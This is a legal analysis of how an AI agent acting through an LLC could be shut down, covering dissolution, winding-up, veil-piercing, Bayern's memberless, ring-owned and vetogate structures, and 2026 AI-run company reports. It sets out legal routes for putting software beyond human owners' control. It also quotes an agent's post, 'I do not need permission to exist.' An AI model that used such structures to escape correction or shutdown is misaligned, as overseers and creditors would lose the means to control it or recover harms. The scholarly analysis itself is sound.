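# Shutting Down an AI Agent That Acts Through an LLC: Dissolution, Winding-Up and Veil-Piercing

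## What an LLC is and what "shutting down" could mean

A limited liability company, or LLC, is a form of business available in every American state, and many LLCs are small businesses with a single owner. An LLC is legally separate from its owners, so it can buy a house, sign a lease, open a bank account, sue and be sued under its own name. Its owners run it largely by a private contract, and the law gives them wide freedom over the terms. That freedom lets an owner hand every business decision to a computer program, which can then buy, sell and hire through the company. If such a program did serious harm, people would probably turn first to the law's existing ways of ending a company and making the people behind it pay.

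Bayern (2014) argued in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* that digital currency lets software hold and spend money without a bank, and that an LLC with no owners could let it make contracts, own property and bring lawsuits. LoPucki (2018) warned in *Algorithmic Entities* that companies with no human in control would have their greatest advantage in crime, and that governments competing to sell company charters would find such companies almost impossible to regulate.

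### The parts of an LLC

Software needs a company because the law treats a program as property, like a truck or a patent. As LoPucki explains, a program can't own anything or legally bind people to carry out its decisions; only a legal entity can. He writes that a business run by software needs an entity (here, the LLC), the algorithm, a computer to run it on, internet access, and the ability to pay for all of these.

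An LLC is easy to form. Under the Delaware Code's *Limited Liability Company Act*, one or more authorized persons file a certificate of formation with the Secretary of State. The certificate must give the company's name, the address of its registered office, and the name and address of its registered agent. The members decide whether to include anything else, so the public filing need not show who owns the company or whether a program makes its decisions. The company exists from filing, or from a later date named in the certificate, until the certificate is cancelled.

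An LLC can form in one state and do business in almost any other, but the law of the state where it formed still governs its internal affairs, so the choice of that state matters more than the location of the business. By LoPucki's figures, Delaware earned more than a quarter of its 2005 revenue from company charters. Many other jurisdictions have adopted versions of a model statute, the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act (RULLCA). One version is the *Limited Liability Companies* chapter of the Code of the District of Columbia, which differs from Delaware's law on several points that bear on an AI agent.

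The owners of an LLC are its members, and by default they also manage it. In Delaware, members who hold more than half of the interest in the profits decide, while under the Code of the District of Columbia each member has an equal say. The members can instead appoint managers, who need not be owners. In the District, a majority of the members can remove a manager at any time without giving a reason, but only if there are members to do so.

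An LLC's members and managers must be legal "persons." Under the Delaware Code, these include human beings, partnerships, trusts, corporations, governments and other LLCs. A program is neither an individual nor an entity, so an AI agent cannot be a manager in its own name. It gets its power from the operating agreement, the contract that sets how the company is run, which can direct the company to do whatever the program decides.

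In Delaware, an LLC's operating agreement, which the statute calls a "limited liability company agreement", can be written, oral or implied, and it binds the company whether or not the company signs it. Bayern points out in *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law* that some businesses already pay their owners by formulas that software calculates and no human fully understands. A court will enforce the result if the agreement provides for it. Under the Code of the District of Columbia, however, an operating agreement cannot remove the company's capacity to be sued, vary the rules on registered agents, or excuse a dissolved company from winding up.

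A registered agent is the person or firm that a company must name to receive lawsuits and official notices, and the term is unrelated to AI agents. In Delaware, the registered agent can be a resident of the state, another company, or the LLC itself if it keeps an office there. Its duties include accepting and forwarding court papers. If a company has no human staff, the registered agent's address may be the only fixed address where a court can reach it. The software may still not understand what arrives. Bayern suggested in 2014 that states could serve such companies with digitally signed messages, and thought that moving from a mailing address to email would be a small step.

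Limited liability means that only the company owes its debts. Open Casebook's *Limited Liability* uses the example of an investor who buys a $10 share in a bike shop. If someone is injured there, the investor ordinarily doesn't risk losing a home, and the same protection covers the members of an LLC. Under the Delaware Code, no member or manager owes the company's debts "solely by reason of" holding that position. But as Bayern notes, the protection does not cover wrongs that people commit themselves, so a programmer who carelessly releases a dangerous system may have to pay for the damage with or without an LLC.

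### Dissolution, winding-up, cancellation and veil-piercing

Dissolution is the legal event that ends a company's ordinary business and starts its winding-up. The members can agree to dissolve the company, and a court order or the loss of the last member can also dissolve it. Under the Code of the District of Columbia, a dissolved company continues, but "only for the purpose of winding up". The Delaware Code allows many dissolutions to be revoked at any time before cancellation.

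Winding-up is the work that follows dissolution. Whoever is in charge collects the company's assets, pays its creditors, and then distributes what is left to its members. This can take a while, and the Code of the District of Columbia permits a dissolved company to preserve its business as a going concern for a reasonable time, so it can still lawfully serve customers.

Cancellation ends the company's legal existence. In Delaware, this normally happens when a certificate of cancellation is filed after winding-up is complete, but a company can also be cancelled for other reasons, such as failing to replace a registered agent that has resigned. If business remains unfinished after cancellation, a creditor can still ask the Court of Chancery, which hears Delaware's company cases, to appoint a receiver, a person who takes control of a company or its property under the court's authority.

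In veil-piercing, a court makes an owner or controller pay a company's debts despite limited liability, but this does not end the company. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit, in *Sky Cable, LLC v. DIRECTV, Inc.* (2018), described it as treating the company and its members as identical, and noted that Delaware's courts reserve it for exceptional circumstances. The law professor Peter Oh, in *Veil-Piercing Unbound*, regards it as a secondary remedy because it arises only when a creditor cannot enforce a claim against the company itself.

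### Four things "shut down" may mean

In everyday speech, shutting down a rogue business sounds like a single act. For an agent that acts through an LLC, it could refer to any of four outcomes:

1. The company ends. It dissolves, winds up and leaves the register, after which it can no longer make contracts or own property.
2. Someone takes its assets. A creditor, a receiver or a public authority gains control of the company's money and property, and the agent can no longer spend it.
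3. A person pays. A human being, or a firm with human owners, covers the harm out of their own funds.
4. The program stops running. No copy of the software continues to operate, whether on the company's servers or on anyone else's.

The test for each legal tool is which of these four outcomes it brings about. There is no reason to expect one tool to bring about all four at once, because they depend on different things. The company's existence depends on an entry in a state register. Whoever controls the accounts controls its money. Making a person pay requires a defendant whom a court can find and who has assets. The program needs a working computer to run.

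Dissolving a company may not get its creditors paid, even when a human runs it. In the *Sky Cable* case, Randy Coley's company had contracted to supply DIRECTV's television channels to 168 rooms at a Virginia resort. By 2011 he was receiving payment for more than 2,500 units while still paying DIRECTV for the original 168. A federal court entered judgment against him and the company for $2,393,000. Coley then apparently dissolved the company, and DIRECTV was unable to collect anything from him, since he allegedly had few assets in his own name. Several of his other LLCs held or managed the property. More than two years after the first judgment, the trial court made three of those LLCs liable for his debt. This is called reverse veil-piercing, because it holds a company liable for its owner's debts rather than the owner for the company's. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit upheld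 that decision in 2018.

With software the gap can be wider, because a program may not need the company. Bayern's original example was a program with no legal entity behind it, which stored customers' data, took payment in bitcoin and used the proceeds to buy more processing and storage. Cancelling an LLC removes one item from LoPucki's list of five. The program can no longer lawfully hold a bank account or enforce a contract, and some suppliers may refuse to deal with a customer that does not legally exist. But the algorithm, the computer and the internet connection may all still be there, along with any digital money that nobody has seized.

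Seizing the LLC's money can stop the program by leaving it unable to pay for its servers. But the servers may keep running until the next bill falls due, and a program with funds elsewhere can pay that bill too. Making a person pay affects the program even less directly. An owner facing a large judgment has a strong reason to switch the program off, if the owner still can. But LoPucki is concerned with companies whose human creators have given up the ability to modify the algorithm. In such a case, the victims may receive full compensation from a person while the program keeps running.

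Stopping the program does not end the LLC either. If a server company shuts the program off, the LLC stays on the register with its bank balance and its debts, and nobody may be left to answer letters on its behalf. Whether this counts as a shutdown depends largely on who is asking. Customers with unpaid claims would have gained very little, but a public authority trying to halt an ongoing fraud might consider its goal met and treat the remaining company as a formality.

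### An example: Harbor Hosting LLC

Harbor Hosting LLC is an invented company that sells online storage, much like the business in Bayern's example. It has no human employees. An AI agent runs it, setting prices, accepting customers, paying suppliers and deciding what to do with the profits.

Harbor Hosting has $300,000 in a bank account and $200,000 in cryptocurrency, for a total of $500,000. The bank account is in the company's name. The cryptocurrency can be spent only with a private key, a secret code that the program holds. The company owes $900,000 to customers because it lost files they had paid it to keep.

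The agent operates in two places. Its program runs on servers that Harbor Hosting rents from a data-center business, and the same servers store the company's records and the private key. When a decision requires judgment, the program sends a request to an AI model that another company runs on its own machines and also sells to thousands of other customers. Harbor Hosting pays both suppliers, and neither owns any share of it.

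Harbor Hosting also has a registered agent in the state where it was formed. That state and the company's ownership will vary in this example, because the legal outcome depends on both. In some versions, the sole member is a human. In others, the last member has left, or the only member is another LLC with no human behind it.

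## How software comes to control an LLC

*Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (Bayern 2019) describes four steps by which a founder can put software in charge of an LLC. The last step leaves the company with no owner. The companies that startups advertised as AI-run in 2026 seem not to have taken that last step.

### Bayern's four steps

1. The founder forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder has the LLC adopt an operating agreement under which the company acts as the program determines, within whatever conditions the agreement sets.
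3. The founder transfers to the LLC the machines that the program runs on, and any intellectual property that would restrict its use.
4. The founder leaves, and the LLC has no members.

In the Harbor Hosting example, a founder would file the certificate, sign an agreement that identifies the program, transfer the copyright in the program's code, and resign. The transfer would be incomplete, because the founder could pass on Harbor Hosting's contracts with its suppliers but not the suppliers' servers or the AI model. An agent built this way depends on its suppliers regardless of who owns the LLC.

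An ordinary entrepreneur has little reason to take the fourth step, because no owner would be left to receive the profits. Bayern, Burri and colleagues (2017), in *Company Law and Autonomous Systems*, imagine a wealthy founder who wants a digital archive to last forever and does not trust future managers to maintain it. Such a person might prefer to fund the software and leave. The criminals LoPucki worries about might do the same to distance themselves from the company.

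The program does not have to be very capable. Bayern's examples include an online broker of computing power and an automated escrow service, which holds money until both sides of a deal have performed. Lawsuits are harder for a program to handle, and a company that ignores one can lose by default. Bayern proposes that the founder hire a lawyer in advance, with authority only to respond to lawsuits. The company remains subject to outside regulation, like any other LLC.

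Hardly anyone disputes the first and third steps, although lawyers once regarded the one-owner company as a loophole. The law professor Lauren Scholz, writing about algorithmic contracts generally, has suggested that an agreement which defers to software in an open-ended way may be too indefinite to enforce. Bayern replies that courts enforce much vaguer agreements, and that a drafter can make this one as definite as necessary. The main dispute is over the fourth step. Matthew Scherer, Bayern's most persistent critic, argues that courts would not let an LLC continue once its only member had gone. Whether it could continue depends on each state's dissolution rules.

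### How a program's output becomes a company's act

The second step relies on the claim that an enforceable agreement can attach legal consequences to facts that people can observe. A lease, for example, can provide that the rent rises with inflation, which binds landlord and tenant to a number that neither chose. Bayern's *The Implications of Modern Business–Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* (2017) extends this to software, because a program's output is also an observable fact. Bayern and his co-authors call this the "algorithm-agreement equivalence principle", under which an operating agreement can adopt the state of any physical system as the act of the company.

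Suppose Harbor Hosting's agreement provides that the company accepts any customer contract carrying the program's digital signature. When the program signs a contract, anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature is genuine. If a dispute follows, the court has to decide whether the condition in the agreement occurred, not whether the program understood or intended anything. If the condition occurred, the company has a contract.

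Bayern requires the program to have "verifiable" states or output, using the word roughly as economists who study contracts do, to mean that a court could establish what they are. The program need not be intelligent, and in principle a thermometer reading would qualify. The program itself gains no rights, since its output only directs how the company uses the company's rights. Bayern leaves constitutional rights out of his argument.

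A court might struggle to verify what an agent decided. Harbor Hosting's records sit on the same servers as the program, so the best evidence of a decision may be a log that the program could have altered. Two copies of an agent can also give different answers to the same question, so the agreement would have to specify which copy counts. A careful drafter could deal with both problems, for example by requiring a signature and a log that an outside firm keeps. But an agreement that merely commits the company to "whatever the AI decides" would leave much open to dispute, and Scholz's objection is stronger against it.

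The founder can stay under this principle. Bayern notes that an algorithm can direct part of an existing company's business, to the same extent that an ordinary contract could.

### Ring ownership

Bayern proposes a fallback if a state requires every LLC to have a member. The founder forms two LLCs as the sole member of both, and each adopts an operating agreement that defers to the program. The founder then has each LLC admit the other as a member before withdrawing from both. Each LLC now has a member, as the statute requires, but no human owns either.

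Two companies that own each other in a ring face an obstacle if they are corporations. Delaware's corporation statute bars a company from voting its own shares, including those it holds through another corporation that it controls. Legislators wanted to stop directors from using such holdings to keep themselves in power. The typical LLC statute has no equivalent rule. Bayern adds that the ring would work for LLCs even under such a rule, because their operating agreements would stay in effect without either LLC voting.

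If Harbor Hosting belonged to such a ring, a customer who looked for its owner would find a second LLC that Harbor Hosting itself owned. The two LLCs could also be in different states, which Bayern expects would make it harder to gather evidence and to determine which court has power over which company.

### Vetogates

The other fallback keeps human members but makes them powerless. It relies on "vetogates", a political science term for the points at which opponents can block a proposed law. Private agreements can also contain vetogates. For example, many small companies require more than a simple majority to change anything important. Bayern's idea is to take that practice to an extreme.

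He imagines an LLC with 1,000 members, chosen largely at random from around the world, who each accept a small payment to join. The operating agreement lets the program run the business, and any new business decision or amendment needs the agreement of 990 members. Getting even 100 of them to one meeting would be difficult. To rule out a successful vote, the organizer also pays 20 members to promise to vote no on everything, which leaves at most 980 who can vote yes. LLC statutes generally do not require annual meetings, and modern law permits agreements about how to vote.

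A much smaller group would be enough. Four people who all want the program to run the company could remain members, require unanimous consent to interfere with the program, and sign private contracts promising not to interfere or ask a court to dissolve the company. Any one of them could then stop the other three from taking control.

The software's control is weaker when a single founder stays on as the only member, because by default that founder can rewrite the operating agreement at any time and take the profits. But RULLCA allows the agreement to restrict even a sole member by requiring an outsider's approval, or the satisfaction of some condition, for any amendment. Under Bayern's principle, a drafter could presumably make that condition a specific output of the program, so that the owner could not change the agreement without it.

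A vetogate can fail if a member asks a court to dissolve the deadlocked company, which many statutes allow. A promise not to sue may not hold once a lot of money is at stake. Bayern considers the risk small because courts rarely grant these requests.

### Comparing the structures

The simplest arrangement is an LLC that a person owns and software manages. The operating agreement lets the program make daily decisions, and the owner keeps the power to change the agreement, replace the program or close the business. This is the natural choice for anyone who wants to keep a company's profits but have an agent handle its affairs.

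| Structure | Who owns it | Who decides | Whom a court can summon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-owned LLC | A person, or a firm that people own | The program, until the member overrides it | The company, through its registered agent, and the member |
| Memberless LLC | Nobody | The program, under the operating agreement | The company, through its registered agent; the founder only as a former member |
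| Ring-owned LLCs | Each LLC owns the other | The program, under two operating agreements | Both companies, through their registered agents; the founder only as a former member |

An LLC with vetogates formally belongs in the first row, although its members may have no more control than the departed founder of a memberless LLC. On the University of Oxford's law blog, Bayern (2019) asked whether a company with no members really differs from one with thousands who can act only unanimously. The two differ very little in how the business is run, but a court would see a difference, because members have names and addresses and a judge can order them to testify or to produce the operating agreement.

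The last column of the table also applies only if the court knows which structure it is dealing with. Bayern points out that an outsider would first have to discover the arrangement and then prove it. The people behind it could rewrite the agreement during a case, or name a member who does not exist. That would be dishonest, and possibly criminal, but hard to detect from the public register.

### Other countries

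The LLC is unusually open to control by software. Bayern and his co-authors compared it with German, Swiss and UK law as of 2017 and found that all three made such control harder, mainly by requiring a human in a senior position.

A German limited liability company, the GmbH, can lose its only member, for instance by inheriting its own shares when the owner dies. The prevailing view among German scholars is that it may then exist only for a transitional period before dissolution. One of the main objections to a permanent memberless GmbH has been that it would have nobody to make decisions. Software could now make them, although German law still allows only human beings to serve as directors.

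Switzerland requires a member and at least one human director or managing officer, and it does not allow a subsidiary to own all of its parent's shares. A Swiss foundation has no members, but it needs a board of human trustees and remains under permanent government supervision.

In the United Kingdom, a company must have at least one human director. That rule doesn't apply to a limited liability partnership, which needs two members. Both can be companies, and they can agree to treat a program's acts as the partnership's own. If the members are British companies, each still needs a human director, but two American LLCs might not need any.

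### AI-run companies in 2026

On May 1, 2026, ClawBank, a startup that sells financial services for AI agents, announced that its agent Manfred had formed a company by itself. According to JBizNews, ClawBank cited an Ohio registration for Aineko LLC and claimed that no one had directly instructed the agent to form a company. *ClawBank AI Manfred forms its own US corporation and gets bank account* (Griffin, 2026) reported that the agent had also obtained a federally insured bank account, a cryptocurrency wallet and an Employer Identification Number (EIN), the tax number that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) gives to businesses. Justice Conder, ClawBank's developer, said that to the company's knowledge no AI agent had done this before.

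Accounts conflict on what Conder himself did. BlockEden.xyz's *Manfred Has an EIN* (2026) says "No human signed the founding documents" and that no human typed the answers into the IRS website. But Rentier Digital's *An AI Just Got a Bank Account* says Conder signed as the LLC's "legal guarantor" and is responsible for its debts and wrongs. The same post says the agent filled in the IRS form and, a few paragraphs later, that Conder filled in a form. It shows no document for the guarantee. A guarantee is normally a promise to a particular creditor, such as a bank, so even a genuine one would not necessarily make Conder liable for everything the company does.

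The IRS's *Instructions for Form SS-4* (2025) require every applicant for a tax number, other than a government body, to name a "responsible party", who must be a human being. The IRS defines the responsible party as the person who ultimately owns or controls the entity, or who has ultimate effective control over it. Anyone applying online also needs a principal officer, owner or similar person with a valid taxpayer number. So if Aineko LLC's application was truthful, it named a human with real power over the company, though the software may well have typed every answer.

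The order of events is also unclear. BlockEden.xyz describes an account opened in the company's own name after the tax number arrived. But JBizNews reports that a manifesto published under Manfred's name mentioned a bank account before the Ohio registration. If so, that account must have belonged to a person or entity other than Aineko LLC.

ClawBank has shown that software can complete most of the paperwork for a company. The public claims went further. Da Costa reports in *AI Agent Files Its Own Company Papers and Opened a Crypto Wallet* that the agent's X account carried the line "I do not need permission to exist. I am the precedent." No report describes Conder giving up ownership, the step that would make Aineko LLC memberless, so the company is most likely still human-owned. The operating agreement would settle the matter, but it is private.

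In July 2026, ClawBank and another startup, Shodai, announced that two incorporated agents had negotiated and signed a contract, written both as legal prose and as executable code, for the purchase of a logo. Conder told Unchained, a cryptocurrency news outlet, that the deal was not a scripted demonstration, but also that he had given the agents the goal of finding another legal entity and buying or selling something. The agents apparently chose this deal after a human had told them to make one.

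Meow, a San Francisco startup, sells a more ordinary version of the service. The Miami Herald reported that an AI agent using Meow can form a company, get a tax number, open a business bank account and send payments from a single typed instruction. Meow's *Form Your LLC in Claude* describes a user forming a Delaware LLC through Anthropic's AI model. The user still had to give an identity-checking service a Social Security number, a driver's license and a selfie, but everything after that ran without further prompts.

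The requirements in Meow's *Business Banking Account for an LLC* include an operating agreement that shows who has authority to open accounts and a government photo ID for each authorized signer. Archetype's *Meow Lets AI Agents Open and Run Bank Accounts* states, "The agent isn't the legal account holder." The holder is the human or company whose identity the bank has checked. The customer can decide how much the agent may do alone, from full autonomy to human approval of its actions.

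Meow's *Why Every AI Agent Should Have Its Own LLC* also recommends that customers form a separate LLC for each agent, all owned by the operator's parent company, so that one agent's mistake does not put the others' money at risk. Meow concedes that a court might still pierce the veil. Unlike Bayern's memberless company, each of these LLCs has an owner. But someone harmed by one agent could recover only from that agent's LLC, and only as much as it held, unless a court held the parent company or its owners liable.

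The IRS rules slow this down slightly, since the agency issues only one tax number per responsible party per day. They would cause more trouble for a founder following Bayern's steps, because a company must report a change of responsible party within 60 days. A founder who had given up control could not truthfully remain on the form, and a memberless LLC might have nobody to name instead. The company would still exist, but it could have more difficulty keeping a bank account without giving false information.

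### State laws against AI personhood

Several states have passed or considered laws that deny legal personhood to AI. Utah's 2024 statute forbids government bodies in the state to grant or recognize it. *The Personhood Predicament*, a podcast episode from the law firm Paul, Weiss, lists Idaho's H.B. 720, a Tennessee act and Ohio's H.B. 469 among its sources. The Ohio bill, which would declare AI systems nonsentient and prohibit their legal personhood, matters most for Manfred because Aineko LLC is an Ohio company. It had not become law when Rentier Digital wrote about the agent in mid-2026.

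An ordinary LLC run by software may fall outside these bans on AI personhood, because the legal person is the company and the software is only something it uses. Bayern accepted that software is not a legal person and designed his technique to work without giving it any new legal rights, so a statute that withholds those rights does not stop the technique from working.

This argument is strongest for a human-owned LLC. If the LLC has no members, a state could reply that the company consists only of the software, so recognizing the company amounts to recognizing the software. A court might accept that, particularly in a case involving serious harm. But the court would need some basis for treating a validly registered company as nonexistent, and if the LLC was formed in another state, that state's law would normally govern its internal affairs.

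The Ohio bill as introduced would go further and bar AI systems from serving as a company's officer, director or manager. That ban may still not cover an operating agreement like Bayern's, in which the program holds no office and the company has only agreed to act on its output. A state that wanted to prevent this arrangement would do better to regulate the LLC than the AI, for example by requiring a human manager, much as German and Swiss law already do. According to Fortune (2026), Delaware is instead considering a new type of company that an AI agent would openly manage, with a single member responsible for keeping it adequately funded.

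## Automatic dissolution of a company without members

Under many American LLC statutes, a company that goes without members for long enough dissolves automatically, with no court order or filing. This rule conflicts with Bayern's fourth step, in which the founder leaves and nobody takes the founder's place. If the founder can override the rule in the operating agreement, software could run the memberless company indefinitely; otherwise, the company will dissolve when the time limit expires.

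### The 90-day rule

The rule is in section 701(a)(3) of RULLCA. Under the District of Columbia's version, published on FindLaw as *§ 29-807.01. Events causing dissolution*, an LLC dissolves on "the passage of 90 consecutive days during which the company has no members".

The exception concerns transferees, those who have acquired a member's right to distributions (the payments a company makes to its owners) without necessarily becoming members. A lender might take over that right, or a child might inherit it. The company survives if transferees who hold the rights to a majority of the distributions agree to admit a particular person, and that person becomes a member. Under a neighboring section, as Justia prints it, a new member can also join within the 90 days on the last member's initiative.

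These provisions make sense for a family business whose only owner has died, because the heirs need time to decide whether to keep it going. But they complicate the founder's exit. The Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Minnesota Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company* defines the right to distributions as one that exists "whether or not the person remains a member". A founder who resigns but keeps that right could therefore probably bring in a human as a new member, who could overrule the program. To leave the software in charge, the founder has to give up the right to distributions too.

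### Delaware and New York

Delaware's rule takes effect sooner. Under the Delaware Code, an LLC dissolves "at any time there are no members", unless a new member joins within 90 days or whatever other period the operating agreement sets. The new member can be the last member's personal representative, such as the executor of a dead member's estate, or someone the representative chooses. It can also be a person admitted under a clause written specifically for a company with no members. In either case, the law treats the new member as having joined when the last one left, so the company legally always had a member.

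New York has a similar rule with a longer deadline. Public.Law's *N.Y. Limited Liability Company Law Section 701* gives the last member's legal representative 180 days, "or such other period" as the agreement provides, to agree in writing to continue the company and join it.

| | RULLCA (D.C. version) | Delaware | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of having no members | Dissolution after the period ends | Dissolution at once, unless a new member joins in time | Dissolution at once, unless a new member joins in time |
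| Default period | 90 consecutive days | 90 days | 180 days |
| Can the agreement change the period? | Probably, though the statute does not say so directly | Yes | Yes |
| Can the agreement remove the rule? | Disputed; the text favors yes | Doubtful | Doubtful |

Bayern relies on New York's clause as well as RULLCA's, and reads it as explicit permission for an LLC to have no members for as long as the agreement provides. But he omits the condition that follows the words he quotes. In both New York and Delaware, the company avoids dissolution only if a new member joins within the period the agreement sets. An agreement could set a period of 500 years, but then nobody would know until the end whether the company had been dissolved all along. A court would have good reason to treat it as dissolved in the meantime.

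Delaware's wording also makes it harder to argue that an LLC agreement can override automatic dissolution. The preceding provision, on dissolution by a vote of the members, opens with "Unless otherwise provided in a limited liability company agreement". The rule on having no members does not, and similar words appear only within its exceptions. Delaware's procedure for reversing this kind of dissolution also requires the admission of a new member, normally by the last member's representative or whoever holds all the interests in the company. A drafter could cite the statute's policy of giving "maximum effect to the principle of freedom of contract", which might persuade a Delaware judge, but a founder would have a stronger argument in a RULLCA state. Virginia might be better still, since according to Bayern its statute sets no default deadline for replacing the last member.

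### Can the operating agreement remove the rule?

Business statutes contain default rules, which apply unless the parties agree otherwise, and mandatory rules, which no agreement can change. A founder could try to remove the 90-day rule in section 701(a)(3) by adding a sentence to the operating agreement before resigning, such as "The company does not dissolve because it has no members." That sentence would work only if section 701(a)(3) is a default rule.

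RULLCA lists the terms that an operating agreement may not include, in section 110 of the 2006 text and section 105 of the 2013 revision. The agreement may generally include any other term, and the statute governs whatever the agreement leaves out.

The list in the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes has eleven entries. One protects a court's power to dissolve the company when a member asks on certain grounds, such as illegal conduct. Another protects the requirement to wind up a dissolved company. No entry mentions the 90-day rule, although that rule comes immediately before the court's power to dissolve in the same section.

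Bayern concludes that the omission makes this provision a default rule, because the drafters chose which parts of the dissolution section to protect and left this one out. He also cites their official comment on the 2013 version, which describes every part of the section as a default rule except the paragraphs on dissolution by a court or by the state. A comment is not law unless a legislature enacts it, but judges often consult the comments on a uniform act, and this one directly addresses the question.

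Matthew Scherer disagreed. By Bayern's account, he argued that RULLCA never expressly authorizes an operating agreement to govern when a company must dissolve. That is hard to reconcile with the list of what an agreement may not vary. If agreements could not affect dissolution at all, the drafters would have had no reason to forbid them from varying the court's power over it.

Two other passages in Minnesota's statute give an opponent of the waiver stronger arguments. An operating agreement may not restrict the statutory rights of people other than members and managers, and a creditor could argue that automatic dissolution protects outsiders. This argument probably fails, because the dissolution section gives creditors no right to have the company dissolve. The statute also defines an operating agreement as the agreement "of all the members", including a sole member, so an opponent could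 argue that a company without members has no agreement and therefore no waiver. That reading goes too far, because it would also leave the company without an agreement during its first 90 days without a member, when the heirs need to know the rules. The definition seems more naturally read as describing who makes the agreement, which then lasts until someone changes it.

### Scherer's objections

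Scherer argued, first in a series of blog posts and then in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018), that a memberless LLC is incompatible with the statutes as a whole. According to Bayern, who quotes and answers him, Scherer starts with how the statutes define an LLC. New York defines it as "an unincorporated organization of one or more persons", so in Scherer's view a company with no members is no longer an LLC.

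Bayern replies that a definition explains a word and doesn't decide when a company ends. New York's definitions apply "unless the context otherwise requires", and its dissolution section expressly covers companies that have lost their last member. He questions how a definition that allows a company to have no members for 180 days can set the longest period allowed. Since 1953 the Uniform Law Commission, which drafts RULLCA, has told its drafters not to put substantive rules in definitions.

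A similar dispute had already arisen in partnership law. The uniform partnership statute defines a partnership as an association of two or more persons, and the law professor Robert Hillman argued that a partnership must therefore dissolve when only one partner remains. Donald Weidner, who had been the statute's reporter, replied that this turned the definition into an extra dissolution rule, when the statute already had three articles on how partnerships break up.

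Scherer argues from structure that LLC statutes provide only for management by members or by managers. Bayern answers that RULLCA defines a member-managed company as any company that is not manager-managed, so every LLC fits one description or the other, whether or not it has members. This answer is technical but effective against this version of the argument. Scherer also pointed out that New York's statute calls a manager "him or her", which he took as a sign that legislators expected humans to have ultimate control. This argument is much weaker, because companies have managed other companies in New York for decades under the same wording.

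The statutes do provide for companies without members, though for a limited purpose. A "shelf LLC" is a company formed in advance and held until a customer wants it. RULLCA permits this, and Bayern treats it as proof that the drafters had considered memberless companies and accepted them. But under Minnesota's statute, a company that has never had a member can do almost nothing except file routine papers, admit a member or dissolve. This suggests that legislators did not want ownerless companies doing business, which supports Scherer's argument about the statute's purpose. Yet the restriction applies only until the company "has or has had at least one member". Harbor Hosting has had a member, its founder, so on a literal reading it keeps its full powers after the founder leaves, which helps Bayern.

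Scherer's case is strongest on the purpose of the statutes. The Delaware and New York rules, and the rights RULLCA gives transferees, all seem meant to find a new owner for a business that has lost one. Using them to ensure that no owner ever appears serves nearly the opposite purpose. Whether that matters depends on how much weight a court gives to purpose when the statute's words allow the result.

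### Would a court call the result absurd?

Courts sometimes refuse to apply a statute literally if the result would be absurd. Bayern accepts this, and says he would happily abandon a literal reading even if its results were merely bad. But he argues that a court would need a concrete reason to object, and might struggle to find one by the time a case arose.

Bayern imagines a robot that buys a house for $350,000 through an LLC with no members. Eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000, the neighbors learn who owns it and sue. Bayern asks what dissolving the company would achieve. The seller has no obvious right to take the house back and also keep the money, and the neighbors have suffered no legal wrong. An online service might have completed millions of transactions before anyone challenged it. He adds that judges would struggle to distinguish a forbidden autonomous company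 from a permitted one that is nearly autonomous.

The example works because the robot has harmed nobody. Harbor Hosting owes customers $900,000, so a judge in that case would have real victims to consider and a reason to want someone other than the program controlling the remaining money. Bayern would say that the court should address the harm without questioning how many members the company has. That is a reasonable view of what courts ought to do, but judges faced with bad facts may well use whatever rule is available.

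Bayern also appeals to history. In 1938 the legal writer Warner Fuller observed that hardly any statute expressly authorized a one-person corporation. By 1953 Bernard Cataldo reported that such companies had generally won judicial approval despite occasional doubts, and today nobody questions them. Legislatures have also been moving toward software. Vermont, for example, allows a type of LLC whose governance may run "in whole or in part" on blockchain technology. This history shows that courts can get used to unusual companies. But a one-person company still has a person who can receive and obey a court order, so accepting one did not require judges to give up human control.

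Bayern's last reply is that one permissive state would be enough. Because the law of the state of formation governs a company's internal affairs, a founder could form the LLC wherever judges accept the waiver and then do business elsewhere. The case he cites for this principle comes from Delaware's supreme court, which had good reason to favor the law of the state of formation. A court in another state, hearing claims from its own injured residents, might decide that a company's continued existence is not purely an internal matter. Still, the usual rule favors Bayern, and a state that departed from it would unsettle a principle on which ordinary businesses rely.

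The two men are partly arguing about different things. Bayern has the better case on the text of RULLCA, because the list of protected terms omits the 90-day rule and the official comment calls it a default. His case is considerably weaker on the text of Delaware's and New York's statutes. Neither side can prove from a statute whether judges would find the result absurd or whether other states would respect it, since those are predictions about courts. Even LoPucki, who fears such companies, writes that Bayern "demonstrated" that anyone can give an algorithm legal personhood this way.

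### What courts have said

No court appears to have decided whether an operating agreement can waive the 90-day rule, or whether software can run an LLC after its last member leaves. The closest ruling is *Hellerstein, et al v. Desert Lifestyles, LLC et al* (D. Nev. 2018), a dispute over a Las Vegas golf course.

Homeowners around the course had sued Desert Lifestyles, a California LLC, for failing to maintain it. The federal court had jurisdiction only if the parties were citizens of different states, and an LLC has the citizenship of its members. After deciding to impose sanctions on the company, the court had to determine whether it had jurisdiction at the time. Desert Lifestyles had argued at various points that it was "memberless" and "stateless".

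The judge was not persuaded. He read California's version of RULLCA as requiring at least one member, since only members can choose a manager and the operating agreement must be an agreement of all the members. He found no procedure in the statute for creating an LLC without members. His reasoning is close to Scherer's structural argument and is the best judicial support for Scherer's position.

But the ruling doesn't settle the dispute. It concerned federal jurisdiction, and the judge said state law does not necessarily decide who counts as a member for that purpose. He also acknowledged that a California LLC can lose its members and then dissolve, but he did not consider whether an agreement could prevent the dissolution. *The Memberless LLC And Diversity*, a short commentary on the case, at first leans toward disagreeing with him, because a California LLC exists as soon as the state files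 its papers. It then finds some support for his view in a section that refers to companies having one member, or more than one, "upon formation". Harbor Hosting would also have had a member upon formation, even if it later became memberless.

The judge's findings of fact may matter more to a founder than the judge's reading of the statute. He found that Jon Brooks had ordered the company's formation, lent it the money to buy the course and was entitled to its profits, while the manager followed his directions. On that evidence, Brooks was its sole member. A founder who claims to have left Harbor Hosting but still gives it instructions and collects its profits could expect the same finding. Harbor Hosting would then still have a member, and the 90 days would never have started.

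### The 90 days at Harbor Hosting

Suppose that Harbor Hosting's founder resigns on March 1 (day 0) and gives up all rights to the profits, and that the operating agreement doesn't mention the 90-day rule. The program keeps accepting customers and working as before.

Under RULLCA's default rule, the company dissolves on day 90, at the end of May. The program can carry on as before, because the bank account and the servers still work and it still holds the key to the cryptocurrency. From then on, however, the company may lawfully act only to wind up its business.

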